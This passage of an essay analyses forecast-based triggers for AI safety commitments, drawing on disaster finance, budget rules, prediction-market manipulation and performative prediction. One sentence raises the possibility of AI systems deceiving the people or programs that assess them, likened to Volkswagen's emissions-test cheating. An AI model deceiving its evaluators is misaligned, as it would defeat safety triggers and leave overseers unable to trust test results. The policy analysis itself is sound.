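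The bonds show how badly an observed trigger can work, but most of the delay in the Covid-19 payout came from the trigger's extra conditions. China had recorded more than 2,800 deaths by the end of February 2020 and Iran more than 20, so a trigger based on deaths alone could have paid out about seven weeks earlier.

A forecast trigger might not have done better. On 20 February, Good Judgment's superforecasters gave only a 3% chance that the world would have more than 200,000 confirmed cases a month later, as Scott Alexander pointed out on his blog that April. The total passed 200,000. A trigger set at a 20% probability would still not have fired when the death-count threshold had already been met.

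AI companies could make the same mistake with an observed trigger. A policy might require a failed safety test, confirmation of the result by an outside laboratory and proof of real-world harm before stricter safeguards apply. Each condition reduces false alarms, but waiting for all three could use up the lead time.

### Budget rules that rely on the government's own forecasts

Deficit limits are the closest existing parallel to a company forecasting its own models' capabilities. Euro-area countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. A government over the limit can delay painful cuts by forecasting that growth will soon bring the deficit down.

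Harvard economist Jeffrey Frankel compared official forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries in a 2011 paper on over-optimism in budget agencies. On average, outcomes were worse than governments had forecast, and the gap was larger for longer-range forecasts.

| Average over-optimism | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget balance (% of GDP) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
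| Economic growth (percentage points) | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |

These errors are large compared with a 3% limit. If a country is heading for a 4% deficit in three years, a forecast with the average bias would show 2.5%, and the government would appear to be following the rule.

The euro-area rule was probably part of the cause of the over-optimism. Frankel found that the bias was worse in countries bound by the rule. In a later paper, he and Jesse Schreger found that euro-area governments were especially over-optimistic when their deficits were already above 3%, which is when an honest forecast would have caused them the most trouble. They forecast a rapid improvement that usually didn't come. Some of the over-optimism could still have been an honest mistake, since few forecasters of any kind expected the financial crisis of 2008.

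The longest forecasts had the most bias, which is worrying for AI safety commitments because a forecast trigger is useful mainly for the lead time it gives. A company can skew a three-year forecast with little risk, since the staff who made it may have left before anyone can check it.

### Do independent forecasters help?

Chile is Frankel's main example of success. From 2001 its government had to aim for a target budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy and the price of copper, a major source of its revenue. Independent panels of experts, rather than the finance ministry, estimate the country's trend growth and the long-run copper price, so the ministry can't justify extra spending by forecasting that a boom will last. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not over-optimistic, even in booms. Chile saved much of its copper income before 2008 and could afford to spend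 more in the recession that followed.

But independent experts can still adopt the prevailing view. Chile's panel estimated the long-run copper price at less than $1 a pound in the early 2000s and at about $3 by 2012, after years of rising prices. Copper then fell well below $3 for several years.

The British evidence is more mixed. The government created the Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010 to take over the official forecasts from the Treasury, which had repeatedly underestimated borrowing in the previous decade. A Treasury review in 2015 credited the office with reducing the perception of bias. Independence had removed the political motive for optimism, but through the 2010s the office kept forecasting a recovery in productivity growth that didn't arrive. It made large cuts to its productivity forecast in 2017 and 2025.

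The office must also base its forecasts on the government's stated plans. For more than a decade after 2011, chancellors planned future rises in fuel duty and then cancelled them, so its forecasts showed smaller deficits than anyone seriously expected. Abaluck's AI evaluators would have a similar weakness, because they would assume a company keeps to its current plans.

Frankel and Schreger found that budget forecasts in the euro area were less biased in countries where an independent institution made them. Countries that create such institutions may already have more careful governments, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, the results from Chile and the euro area suggest that forecasts are usually better when the people they constrain don't make them, although the British experience shows that independence doesn't guarantee accuracy.

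### How close is AI to these cases?

Flood payments have four advantages that make a forecast trigger easier to run. The other two cases and AI lack most of them.

| | Flood payments | Pandemic bonds | Budget rules | AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical model | Yes; forecasters can measure the water upstream | The trigger used counts, not a forecast | No; economic models often miss recessions | No, except for the arithmetic of computing power |
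| Many past events | 55 years of river levels, but few severe floods | Few pandemics | Decades of budgets in many countries | Many test scores, no catastrophes |
| Forecaster without a stake | Mostly | An outside firm checked the conditions | Only where an independent body forecasts | Rarely; companies usually forecast their own models |
| Cheap action | Yes, and the cash helps poor families even without a flood | No; investors lose their money | No; governments must cut spending or raise taxes | Testing is cheap, a pause is not |

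The physical model is the advantage of flood forecasting that would be hardest to reproduce for AI. In July 2020 the flood wave took more than two days to travel the 185 km from a station near the Indian border to Sirajganj, so forecasters downstream were partly predicting the arrival of water that someone had already measured. A trend in AI test scores doesn't provide that assurance, because nobody can observe next year's model in advance.

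The EU's rule that companies must notify the Commission about large training runs comes closest on this point, because a company can calculate how much computing power it will use. The company makes the forecast itself, but the Commission can check the figure later.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest match to Bangladesh's readiness trigger in the action it requires, which is preparation. But Google decides for itself whether a model has reached the threshold, so it has the same conflict of interest as a finance ministry. Companies also have this conflict when they make the forecasts that the EU code requires, but they have less reason to skew them because no safeguard depends on them.

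Anthropic's "observe or expect" clause is more like a deficit rule than an aid trigger, because Anthropic both makes the forecast and has to act on it. The budget evidence suggests that the company would have found it much harder to declare the threshold met if that had still meant pausing.

Abaluck's proposal would have outsiders make the forecasts, the change that helped most with budgets. But these evaluators would have no physical model and no past catastrophes to learn from, and their forecasts would trigger a pause, which is closer to evacuation than to handing out water tablets. The Ugandan managers wouldn't include evacuation in an automatic plan even though they had river forecasts.

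An AI commitment would resemble the flood schemes much more closely if an outside group's forecast of a measurable capability triggered extra tests or early security work. The invented commitment for the weapons adviser requires only a laboratory trial at its 5% level, and that trial would show how accurate the forecasters were even if the alarm proved false.

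## How could a forecast trigger be manipulated?

The easiest way for a company to manipulate a forecast is to control what the forecasters know, because often it only has to withhold information. People can also trade to move a prediction market's price, interfere with the event being forecast or with whoever judges it, or influence the choice of forecasters and the wording of the question. Companies will usually want a low forecast, but a rival or a campaigner for a pause may want a high one. Triggers based on observed capabilities have most of the same weaknesses, some of them to a greater degree.

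### Trading to move the price

If a commitment depends on a market price, some people have a reason to trade at a loss. A company that must act if the market-implied probability of an event reaches 20% could push that probability down to 18% by buying contracts that pay out if the event doesn't happen.

Early experiments suggested that other traders would counteract this. In 2006, Robin Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter reported on laboratory markets for an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to identify the payout. In some markets, the experimenters paid certain traders extra for a high median price. According to *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011), this manipulation failed because the other traders knew which way these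 traders would push the price and allowed for it. But *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* (2020) describes a larger attempt to replicate the 1988 experiment that supplied this design, and the replication largely failed. Prices in such markets may therefore contain little accurate information for a manipulator to distort.

In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) tested manipulation in real markets by placing bets of $500 and $1,000 at racetracks and then cancelling them. The bets visibly moved the odds compared with those on similar horses, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Camerer's 1996 draft concluded that bettors had not mistaken the bets for inside information, while the published version found that some had. The bets stood for only about 12 minutes, and their effect was gone within about 20.

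In the largest field experiment, the effects lasted much longer. For *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) randomly divided 817 markets on Manifold, where users traded with play money they could convert into charitable donations, into three groups. They pushed prices up by 5 percentage points in one group, pushed them down by 5 in another, and left the third alone. The table shows how far apart prices in the two manipulated groups were afterwards.

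| Time after the trade | Gap between the groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 |
| 1 week | 7.5 |
| 30 days | 6.9 |
| 60 days | 5.6 |

More than half of the effect therefore remained two months after a single trade in each market. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded markets that would have cost more than about $2 worth of play money to move, so the result applies to thin markets. They repeated the experiment in 110 markets whose currency people could exchange for dollars. Moving a price by 4 points cost $15.72 on average and never more than $175. The gap shrank over the next six days but didn't close.

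Markets with more traders than the median recovered faster. After a week, 33% of the effect had disappeared in those markets, compared with 17% in the rest. Where Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, 47% had disappeared, compared with 23% elsewhere, though this difference could be due to chance. Traders who can look up a second estimate have less reason to believe a manipulated price.

A determined manipulator can do more damage than these small pushes did. In Deck and colleagues' laboratory markets, eight traders each received a clue that was right two-thirds of the time. Without a manipulator, the average price correlated at 0.59 to 0.69 with the best estimate from all the clues. When the experimenters added a manipulator who knew the truth, had a third of the market's money, and earned more the more they misled observers, the correlation fell to 0.02. The experimenters deliberately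 favoured the manipulator and ran only one session of each version. Still, a large AI company could easily have a third of the money in a small market, and it would care much more about its product than about its trading losses.

Deck and colleagues found that open offers to buy and sell stayed informative. A trigger could use those offers instead of the last price, but manipulators would then have a reason to post misleading ones.

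Fear of manipulation can do harm even when nobody is manipulating. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) had groups of four "managers" watch a market and vote on a policy. The highest price identified the right policy in over 90% of markets without manipulators. When managers knew only that there was a 50% chance of manipulators, they trusted these accurate prices too little and lost 37% of what they could have gained.

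When manipulators were present, the policy with the highest price was still the correct one in 68% to 75% of markets. Each manager earned 400 points for choosing a correct policy, lost 400 for a wrong one, and earned 100 for keeping the status quo. Always following the price would therefore have earned an average of 144 to 200 points, but the managers averaged less than the 100 they could have earned by ignoring the market and keeping the status quo. An automatic trigger would have done better than the managers here, though it would also have followed the price in the markets where the manipulators succeeded.

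### What would it cost to hold a price down?

The cost depends on how much money is in the market. Manifold's prices come from an automated trader. In the simplest version, it holds Y contracts that pay $1 if the event happens ("yes") and N that pay $1 if it doesn't ("no"). It sets the probability at N/(N + Y), and after each trade it keeps Y × N the same. The money needed to push the probability down from p to r is

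√(Y × N) × [√((1 − r)/r) − √((1 − p)/p)]

If a contract on the trial in the invented commitment has an automated trader with holdings worth $100,000, the developer has to spend about $30,000 to push the probability from 22% to 18%. That buys about 37,900 "no" contracts at an average of 80 cents each. If the real chance of the event is 22%, each contract is worth 78 cents, so the developer's expected loss is only about $800.

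The cost of manipulation also depends on how the price is measured. If the commitment uses one reading a month at a fixed time and requires two high readings in a row, the developer only has to push the price down for every second reading, at an expected cost of less than $5,000 a year. Averaging the price over the whole month is a better rule. But even if other traders corrected the price every day and the developer pushed it down again each time, the developer's expected loss would be about $290,000 a year, with at most $11 million tied up in contracts.

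In the earlier example, building $2 billion of security a year early cost about $100 million in lost returns. By putting that work off for a year, the developer would save about 350 times its trading loss. Delaying a successful product could cost far more. For comparison, Asterisk reports only dozens of AI markets on the two biggest platforms, with $25 million in total trading.

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, give the main argument for optimism about how prediction markets handle manipulation. When a manipulator trades at the wrong price, better-informed traders can profit by trading against them. This gives traders more reason to become informed, and in their model, more uncertainty about what price the manipulator wants can make the market more accurate on average. Other traders expect the manipulator's usual bias and allow for it, so it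 doesn't affect the price.

In the hypothetical market, however, informed traders who correct the price stand to gain only the $800 that the developer expects to lose. Few people would spend a week studying laboratory trials for $800. The automated trader's holdings would have to be worth about $35 million before a year of daily manipulation cost the developer as much as it saved. Even a market that large might not deter manipulation, because Rasooly and Rozzi expect a price change of a given size to last longer in a big market, where it costs more to reverse and looks more like the result of real information.

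A thin market should therefore not decide by itself whether a commitment is triggered. A rule could require the market and a paid panel to agree, or use the panel alone. Neither an observed trigger nor a forecast trigger that relies only on a panel has a market price to manipulate.

### Interfering with the outcome

Forecasters predict how a question will be officially resolved, so their forecast falls if they expect the developer to interfere with the test. Suppose a commitment takes effect when the forecast reaches 20%. If a model has a 22% chance of reaching the capability threshold in a fair test, but there is a 30% chance that the developer would block the test or supply a weakened model, a good forecaster should give a probability of about 15%, which is too low to trigger the commitment.

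People can sometimes influence the outcomes that prediction markets bet on. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out words that people had bet he would say. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US prediction markets, has warned platforms about contracts on whether a person will say certain words or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. One person could also settle a contract on wildfires by starting a fire, and *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets* (Paddison, 2026) reports experts' fears that such betting could lead to disaster. A contract on when a company will release a model has the same weakness, because the company chooses the date.

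People can also tamper with the evidence used to settle forecasts. In November 2025 someone edited the Institute for the Study of War's map of Ukraine without authorisation, showing a Russian advance that people had bet on. In April 2026 the French weather service filed a complaint about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at a Paris airport whose readings settled bets. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that Kalshi now uses The Weather Company's data to verify the outcomes of some weather contracts. An outside provider makes tampering harder if it draws on many instruments, but not if it relies on the same single sensor.

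In March 2026, gamblers threatened Emanuel Fabian, a military correspondent for *The Times of Israel*, because his report on an Iranian missile would affect a Polymarket contract and they wanted him to change it. A year earlier, a trader with about a quarter of the votes in Polymarket's dispute system helped settle a $7 million contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal as "yes", although the countries had not signed one. Platforms also have commercial interests. *Polymarket Says Its Markets Reveal The Truth* (Masnick, 2026) discusses a *Wall Street Journal* investigation into Polymarket's use of influencers who faked winning bets.

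The staff who run the weapons adviser's trial would be in Fabian's position. They should publish the protocol in advance, hold no contracts on the result, and keep the raw data for a second institute to check. An observed trigger needs these protections even more, because anyone who spoils the trial stops that trigger from firing, whereas a forecast trigger may already have fired by then.

### Insider trading and the law

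Insider trading is a different problem from manipulation because it usually makes a price more accurate. In April 2026 US prosecutors indicted a special forces soldier, alleging that he bet about $30,000 on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and won more than $400,000. In February 2026 *Wired* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using its confidential information on prediction markets.

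If a developer hid alarming test results, an employee's bets might be the only way for that information to reach a prediction market. But the same employee could profit from leaking secrets or delaying a test. A confidential channel to the forecasters would give them the information without creating those incentives.

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that US commodities law restricts insider trading less than the law on company shares does. Trading on confidential information is generally illegal only if the trader obtained or used it deceptively, in breach of a duty to its source. An employee who bets on an employer's secrets may therefore be breaking the law, while a company that trades on its own unpublished test results may not be. The company would face more legal risk if it made misleading statements or tried to influence the event.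 Some platforms' rules are stricter than the law.

Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that US exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and that new reporting starts on 29 January 2027. This should make it easier to tell whether a developer or its staff are behind a series of trades, but it won't help with platforms outside the CFTC's jurisdiction. On 4 December 2026 the CFTC also approved a rule on how it will judge contracts tied to terrorism, war or unlawful acts, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). A contract on an AI-assisted biological attack would probably face that test, which is another reason to ask forecasters about capabilities rather than attacks.

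### Withholding information

A developer that controls the evidence can manipulate a forecast without trading or tampering with anything. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a dangerous capability at 20%, and the developer has three unpublished test results. Two would each double the odds, and the third would halve them. Forecasters who saw all three would move to 33%. If the developer publishes only the third, they move to 11%.

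Timing can have a similar effect. A developer that knows when the panel meets can publish good news the day before and bad news the day after. With monthly polls, each delay could gain it a month. The developer can also choose what to measure. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, in Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. It ranked far above the version Meta released to the public. A company facing a safety trigger could instead enter a version that scores low. Kalshi uses Arena rankings to settle its weekly contracts on which AI is best, so this tactic can affect forecasts too.

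*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* warns against contracts that depend on a single company's voluntary disclosures. The warning also applies to panels that rely on such disclosures, because they can't easily tell whether the company has shown them everything.

Abaluck proposes that developers above a set level of computing power or capability be required to keep records that auditors can check, give the AI evaluators access to them, and get authorisation for training runs and releases above specified levels of forecast risk. Regular audits would check that the evaluators had received complete information. A company that wilfully hid something important could face large civil penalties, lose permission to train or release models, or face criminal charges. The penalties would be heavier if the concealment foreseeably put the public at catastrophic risk.

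The penalty has to be large because an audit won't catch every case. If hiding a result saves a company $100 million and audits catch one case in five, a fine must exceed $500 million to deter a company that cares only about money. Losing permission to release models could easily cost a leading company more than that. The threat of criminal charges also matters because the managers who decide to hide something don't usually pay the company's fines themselves.

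Audits are weaker against a company that avoids creating unfavorable evidence. If it never runs the hardest test, its records can be complete and still reassuring. The regulator would have to require certain tests on a fixed schedule, preferably run by outsiders with access to the model before the developer adds refusals. Forecasters could also treat a missing result as a bad sign. If they knew that a company always published good results within a week, they would have good reason to suspect a bad result after a month without one.

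Observed triggers are at least as vulnerable to manipulation. A company can make a model look less capable by testing it with poor prompts or too few attempts, and managers have a reason not to declare a threshold crossed if that would stop their business. In the car industry, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had put software in about 11 million diesel cars that could detect an emissions test and make the engine run more cleanly during it. AI systems might also deceive the people or programs that assess them, which would weaken both kinds of trigger.

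If a company hides the only test result, an observed trigger can't fire. A forecast trigger still might, because the panel can use the results of similar models, the general trend and the company's own behaviour. The panel's forecast may be too low, but it need not be zero.

### Choosing the forecasters and the question

A company that can choose the forecasting panel may be able to manipulate the trigger without hiding anything. Before the novice trial, the virologists' median forecast for the AI group was two and a half times the superforecasters'. Both groups were experts in some sense, so a company could defend choosing either.

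Small changes can matter when a forecast is near the trigger. The invented commitment uses the median of 15 forecasts, which is the eighth highest. Suppose the median is 22% and the next forecast down is 19%. If the developer gets a member whose forecast is 22% or higher replaced by someone who says 10%, the median falls to 19% and the trigger doesn't fire. A median still limits what one dishonest member can do. A member who changed an answer from 30% to 100% wouldn't move the median, but would raise an average by almost 5 points.

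The panel's funding can also bias it, because forecasters who want another contract may avoid upsetting the company that pays them. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment from the Indian state of Gujarat that tested a remedy for a similar problem. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the experimenters assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

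To make manipulation harder, an outside institute could make the forecasts. It could draw its 15 members at random from a large pool of people with good forecasting records, and pay them from a levy on all developers. Government budget forecasts are usually less biased when an independent body makes them. The institute can't recheck a forecast by taking a second measurement, as an inspector can with a pollution reading, but it can base part of its members' pay on their accuracy on questions that resolve soon.

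Whoever words the question can shift the forecast without influencing any forecaster. If the hypothetical commitment required 20% of novices to succeed instead of 15%, the probability would be lower and the trigger might never fire. A developer would gain more by getting the higher threshold written into the draft rule than by years of trading, and its case for that threshold would look like part of an ordinary technical disagreement.

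A developer could exploit loose wording in a forecast question. Such wording can lead to disputes over the outcome. In 2025 people traded more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. Several news organisations described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit, but the contract settled as "no". Abaluck's example contract on GPT-7 assumes that OpenAI releases the model without "enhanced biosecurity safeguards" and lists examples of these safeguards, including different levels of access for different customers. OpenAI could add a weak version of them and argue that the forecast no longer applies.

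The drafters can reduce this risk by testing the wording on past models and trials before anyone knows which side it will favour. They should also name an arbitrator and apply any later change only to new forecasts. Observed triggers need the same care, since a company can just as easily argue for a higher test threshold or choose a friendly tester. Observed triggers don't require choosing forecasters, but people still have to judge ambiguous results.

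### Manipulation by people who want a pause

Rivals and campaigners could try to set off a false alarm. In a prediction market, this takes less money than suppressing a real one, because at these probabilities a contract that pays out if the event happens costs about 20 cents, while one that pays out if it doesn't costs about 80 cents. The table uses the same automated trader as before and assumes the starting price is right.

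| Push | Money needed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Down, from 22% to 18% | $30,000 | $800 |
| Up, from 18% to 22% | $7,600 | $700 |

A rival might gain months of sales if a prediction market's price forced a competitor to delay its model. Investors could also profit by betting against the delayed developer's shares. If news of a pause lowered the share price by 5%, someone who had sold $100 million of borrowed shares would make about $5 million.

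Campaigners could instead try to join the panel and give exaggerated forecasts, or leak only the most alarming results. The forecast would be just as unreliable, though their motives may be better than a rival's. Choosing panel members at random and paying them for accuracy protects against forecasts that are deliberately too high or too low. Giving the panel a developer's full results also makes a selective leak less effective.

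Triggers based on observed capabilities are harder to set off falsely than forecast triggers because a rival can't easily make someone else's model more capable. A biased tester could still give novices too much help in a trial or count a doubtful result as a success, but a second laboratory could repeat the trial. Nobody can repeat a forecast in the same way, although a second panel could make its own.

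Requiring a high forecast two months in a row makes a false alarm harder to create, but it also makes a real alarm easier to suppress, because lowering the forecast in either month is enough. If the first high forecast required only a new trial, a rival would gain little by faking it, and a developer would avoid only that trial by suppressing it.

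## Can a forecast stay accurate when acting on it changes the outcome?

A forecast of harm that triggers effective safeguards will usually look wrong afterwards, because the safeguards prevent the harm. Forecasters can largely avoid this problem by predicting a capability that the safeguards don't affect. That doesn't work if the triggered action is a pause in development, because a pause affects the capability too. Nobody has found a reliable way to reward accurate forecasts of human extinction.

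### The forecast that defeats itself

Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of causing some harm if the developer does nothing and a 2% chance if it adds safeguards. The developer has promised to add them if the forecast is 10% or more. If the forecaster reports 20%, the developer adds the safeguards and the chance falls to 2%. If the forecaster anticipates this and reports 2%, the developer does nothing and the chance stays at 20%. Any report below 10% is therefore too low, and any report of 10% or more is too high, by at least 8 percentage points.

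If r is the report and q is the actual chance of harm once the developer has responded, the expected Brier score is

q × (1 − r)² + (1 − q) × r²

| Report | Developer's response | Actual chance of harm | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Nothing | 20% | 0.192 |
| 9.9% | Nothing | 20% | 0.170 |
| 10% | Safeguards | 2% | 0.026 |
| 20% | Safeguards | 2% | 0.052 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting exactly 10%, the lowest number that triggers the safeguards. The forecaster never believes this number, because the chance is 20% without the safeguards and 2% with them. Reporting 20%, the honest answer to the question the developer cares about, doubles the expected penalty.

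The score also rewards false alarms. Suppose the safeguards always remove 90% of the risk, and a model's risk without them is only 5%. An honest report of 5% has an expected score of 0.048. A report of 10% triggers the safeguards, which cut the risk to 0.5%, and gives a better expected score, 0.014. Reporting 10% improves the score in this way whenever the risk without safeguards is above about 1.1%. A forecaster who cared only about the score would therefore report 10% for a model with a 2% risk and for one with a 60% risk, and the developer couldn't tell the two models apart from the forecasts. Unlike deliberate manipulation, this can happen even when the forecaster has no stake in the product.

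Prediction markets create the opposite incentive, because a trader can profit by keeping a high risk hidden. A trader who knows that the risk is 20% can buy contracts for 5 cents that pay $1 if the harm occurs. If the purchases push the price to 10 cents, the developer adds safeguards and the contracts are then worth only 2 cents. A large trader would do better to stop buying at 9 cents and keep quiet, and the developer would then never act.

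### Central banks and failing banks

Economists met this problem when central banks began targeting inflation. A bank that wants 2% inflation could watch private forecasts and raise interest rates whenever they go above 2%. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, show that if a bank does this strictly, there is typically no equilibrium, meaning no set of forecasts that is right given how the bank responds to it. Roughly, if everyone trusts the bank to succeed, everyone forecasts 2% whatever is happening in the economy, and the bank can no longer learn from the forecasts what it needs to respond to. Under looser rules based on forecasts, many sets of expectations can be consistent with the rule.

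Bernanke and Woodford accept that private forecasts may contain useful information, but conclude that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. In a later paper, Woodford describes how several central banks, including those of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand, now base their projections on how they themselves intend to set interest rates. Such a forecast already includes the bank's response, so publishing it doesn't make it wrong. An AI developer could do the same by publishing the 2% along with its plan to add safeguards. The 2% would be accurate, but readers would also need the 20% to tell whether the safeguards were necessary.

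Bank supervisors have a similar difficulty with market prices. A low price for a bank's bonds is a reason to step in, but if investors expect a rescue they bid the price up, and the warning disappears. Knowledge at Wharton calls this a "hall-of-mirrors" effect. Suppose a bond is worth $60 if the supervisor leaves the bank alone and $95 after a rescue, and the supervisor steps in whenever the price is below $70. Neither price is right, because a price of $60 leads to a rescue that makes the bond worth $95, while at $95 the supervisor doesn't step in and the bond is worth only $60.

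Bond, Goldstein and Prescott find in *Market-Based Corrective Actions* that prices can become less revealing once supervisors act on them. They also find that a supervisor's own information complements the market's, since a supervisor who inspects a bank can make sense of a price that would be ambiguous alone. Boleslavsky, Kelly and Taylor (2017) find that informed investors are reluctant to trade heavily on bad news if their trades will prompt an intervention that makes the news worthless. The authority must therefore trade off getting information from the market against using it.

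An AI regulator that relied wholly on a prediction market or a panel of forecasters would be in the weakest position, because it would have no test results of its own to check the forecast against. That is a good reason for a regulator to keep running tests even if it adopts a forecast trigger.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that it made economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that he had gone too far. Let R(r) be the actual probability of an event after someone publishes the forecast r. The forecast is accurate if

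r = R(r)

and at least one such forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. A trigger breaks this condition. In the example, R jumps from 20% to 2% when the forecast reaches 10%, and no accurate forecast exists.

A gradual response would make an accurate forecast possible again. Suppose the developer adds safeguards in proportion to the forecast r, so that the resulting risk is R(r) = 0.2 − 0.9r for forecasts up to 20%. A forecast of 10.5% then leads to safeguards that reduce the risk to 10.5%. Trout's proposed fee is also gradual, because it rises with the forecast risk.

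Even when an accurate forecast exists, it may not score best. In this gradual version, the accurate forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.094 (lower is better). A report of 20% brings in all the safeguards, cuts the risk to 2%, and has an expected score of 0.052. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that under reasonable assumptions the best-scoring report almost never matches what the forecaster believes. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design scoring rules that bring the best report as close as they like to an accurate one, but only if there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, and a sharp trigger has no such limit.

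Several different forecasts can be accurate when the forecast itself affects the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, where forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate because of how readers react. Publishing 90% would make a run much more likely than publishing 10%. Forecasts that a rival is about to reach some AI capability might work the same way if they prompt other companies to speed up.

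Good calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when the predictions shape the outcome, but adds that such predictions are not always desirable. In the trigger example, a forecaster could randomly report just under 10% four times in nine and exactly 10% the other five times. Harm would follow in 4/9 × 20% + 5/9 × 2% = 10% of cases, so the forecasts would look perfectly calibrated even though models would get safeguards at random.

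*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) reports that researchers in performative prediction mostly look for models that perform well on the data their own predictions bring about. The usual method is to retrain on the latest outcomes, which converges if the outcomes aren't too sensitive to the predictions. When a forecast triggers safeguards, retraining can cycle instead. Suppose forecasters see harm from 20% of models and forecast 20%. The developer adds safeguards, and harm falls to 2%. The forecasters then forecast 2%, the developer drops the safeguards, and harm returns to 20%. Abaluck's rule for resuming development avoids this cycle by having forecasters estimate the risk after the restriction ends.

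### Harm given release, and harm because of release

A regulator can try to avoid these problems by asking what will happen under a stated condition, such as the release of a model without extra safeguards. But the answer may be a conditional forecast, which gives the chance of harm among the models that companies choose to release that way. The regulator needs a causal forecast, which gives the chance of harm from releasing a model that way whether or not the company would have chosen to.

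Suppose that half of new models are dangerous, with a 30% chance of causing harm if released, and half are benign, with a 1% chance. Companies can partly tell which is which, so 90% of the models they release are benign. The two forecasts are:

- harm given that a company releases a model: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%
- harm from releasing a model picked at random: 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 30% = 15.5%

A 5% trigger would fire at a risk of 15.5% but not at 3.9%. A regulator deciding whether to allow the release of a model that nobody has screened needs the 15.5% estimate. The 3.9% estimate applies to a model that the company has screened and still wants to release, because the company's choice is itself evidence about the risk. That estimate stays accurate only while companies keep screening as carefully. If the regulator took it as proof that models are safe and dropped its screening rules, the risk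 would climb towards 15.5%.

The same confusion can make a safeguard look harmful. Suppose companies now release every model and add safeguards to 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the benign ones, and that safeguards prevent 80% of the harm. Harm then follows 5.4% of releases with safeguards and 3.9% of those without. Someone comparing the two conditional forecasts would conclude that safeguards increase harm.

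Futarchy is the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to govern by conditional markets. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that the prices in these markets, like raw figures on vitamin D and mortality, reflect correlation rather than causation. People with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomized trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little.

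Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that the bias appears only when three things happen in order: traders set a price, new information comes out, and someone then uses that information to decide. The bias appeared in an experiment with two coins. Coin A had a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B had a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizer would flip whichever coin had the higher price and refund bets on the other. A day before the market closed, the organizer would reveal which way B always landed. Traders bid B far above A from the start because they would get their money back if B turned out to always land tails. The prices were right by the close, when everyone knew which kind of coin B was.

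Hanson's remedy is to use the market price just before the decision and to allow trading by people who know what the decision-maker knows. For AI, this supports Abaluck's proposal to give forecasters inside access. Forecasters who have seen the company's tests learn little more from its decision to release a model. In the example, they would forecast 30% for one model and 1% for another.

### Paying for honest answers about roads not taken

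Even a causal forecast is hard to score if the regulator acts on it. If a forecaster says that harm is 20% likely without safeguards and the developer adds them, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise. Under a 10% trigger, only forecasts below 10% can be checked against what happens. A forecaster who gives every model 20% can therefore never be proved wrong, while forecasters who underestimate the danger sometimes will be. But if the institute pays only for forecasts that it can score, its panel will be tempted instead to stay below the trigger.

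Decision markets, which Hanson proposed in 1999, have this difficulty too. Each option has its own market, and the decision-maker takes the option with the best price and cancels the trades in the other markets. In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that if a decision-maker always takes the option that a forecaster rates best, a scoring rule that rewards accuracy without favouring some outcomes over others cannot guarantee honest forecasts of what the options would do.

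*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the result with a company choosing between solar and wind energy. Market prices imply that solar has a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the trader honestly corrects the solar price, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing, because the wind price was already right. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader can expect a reward for correcting the solar price.

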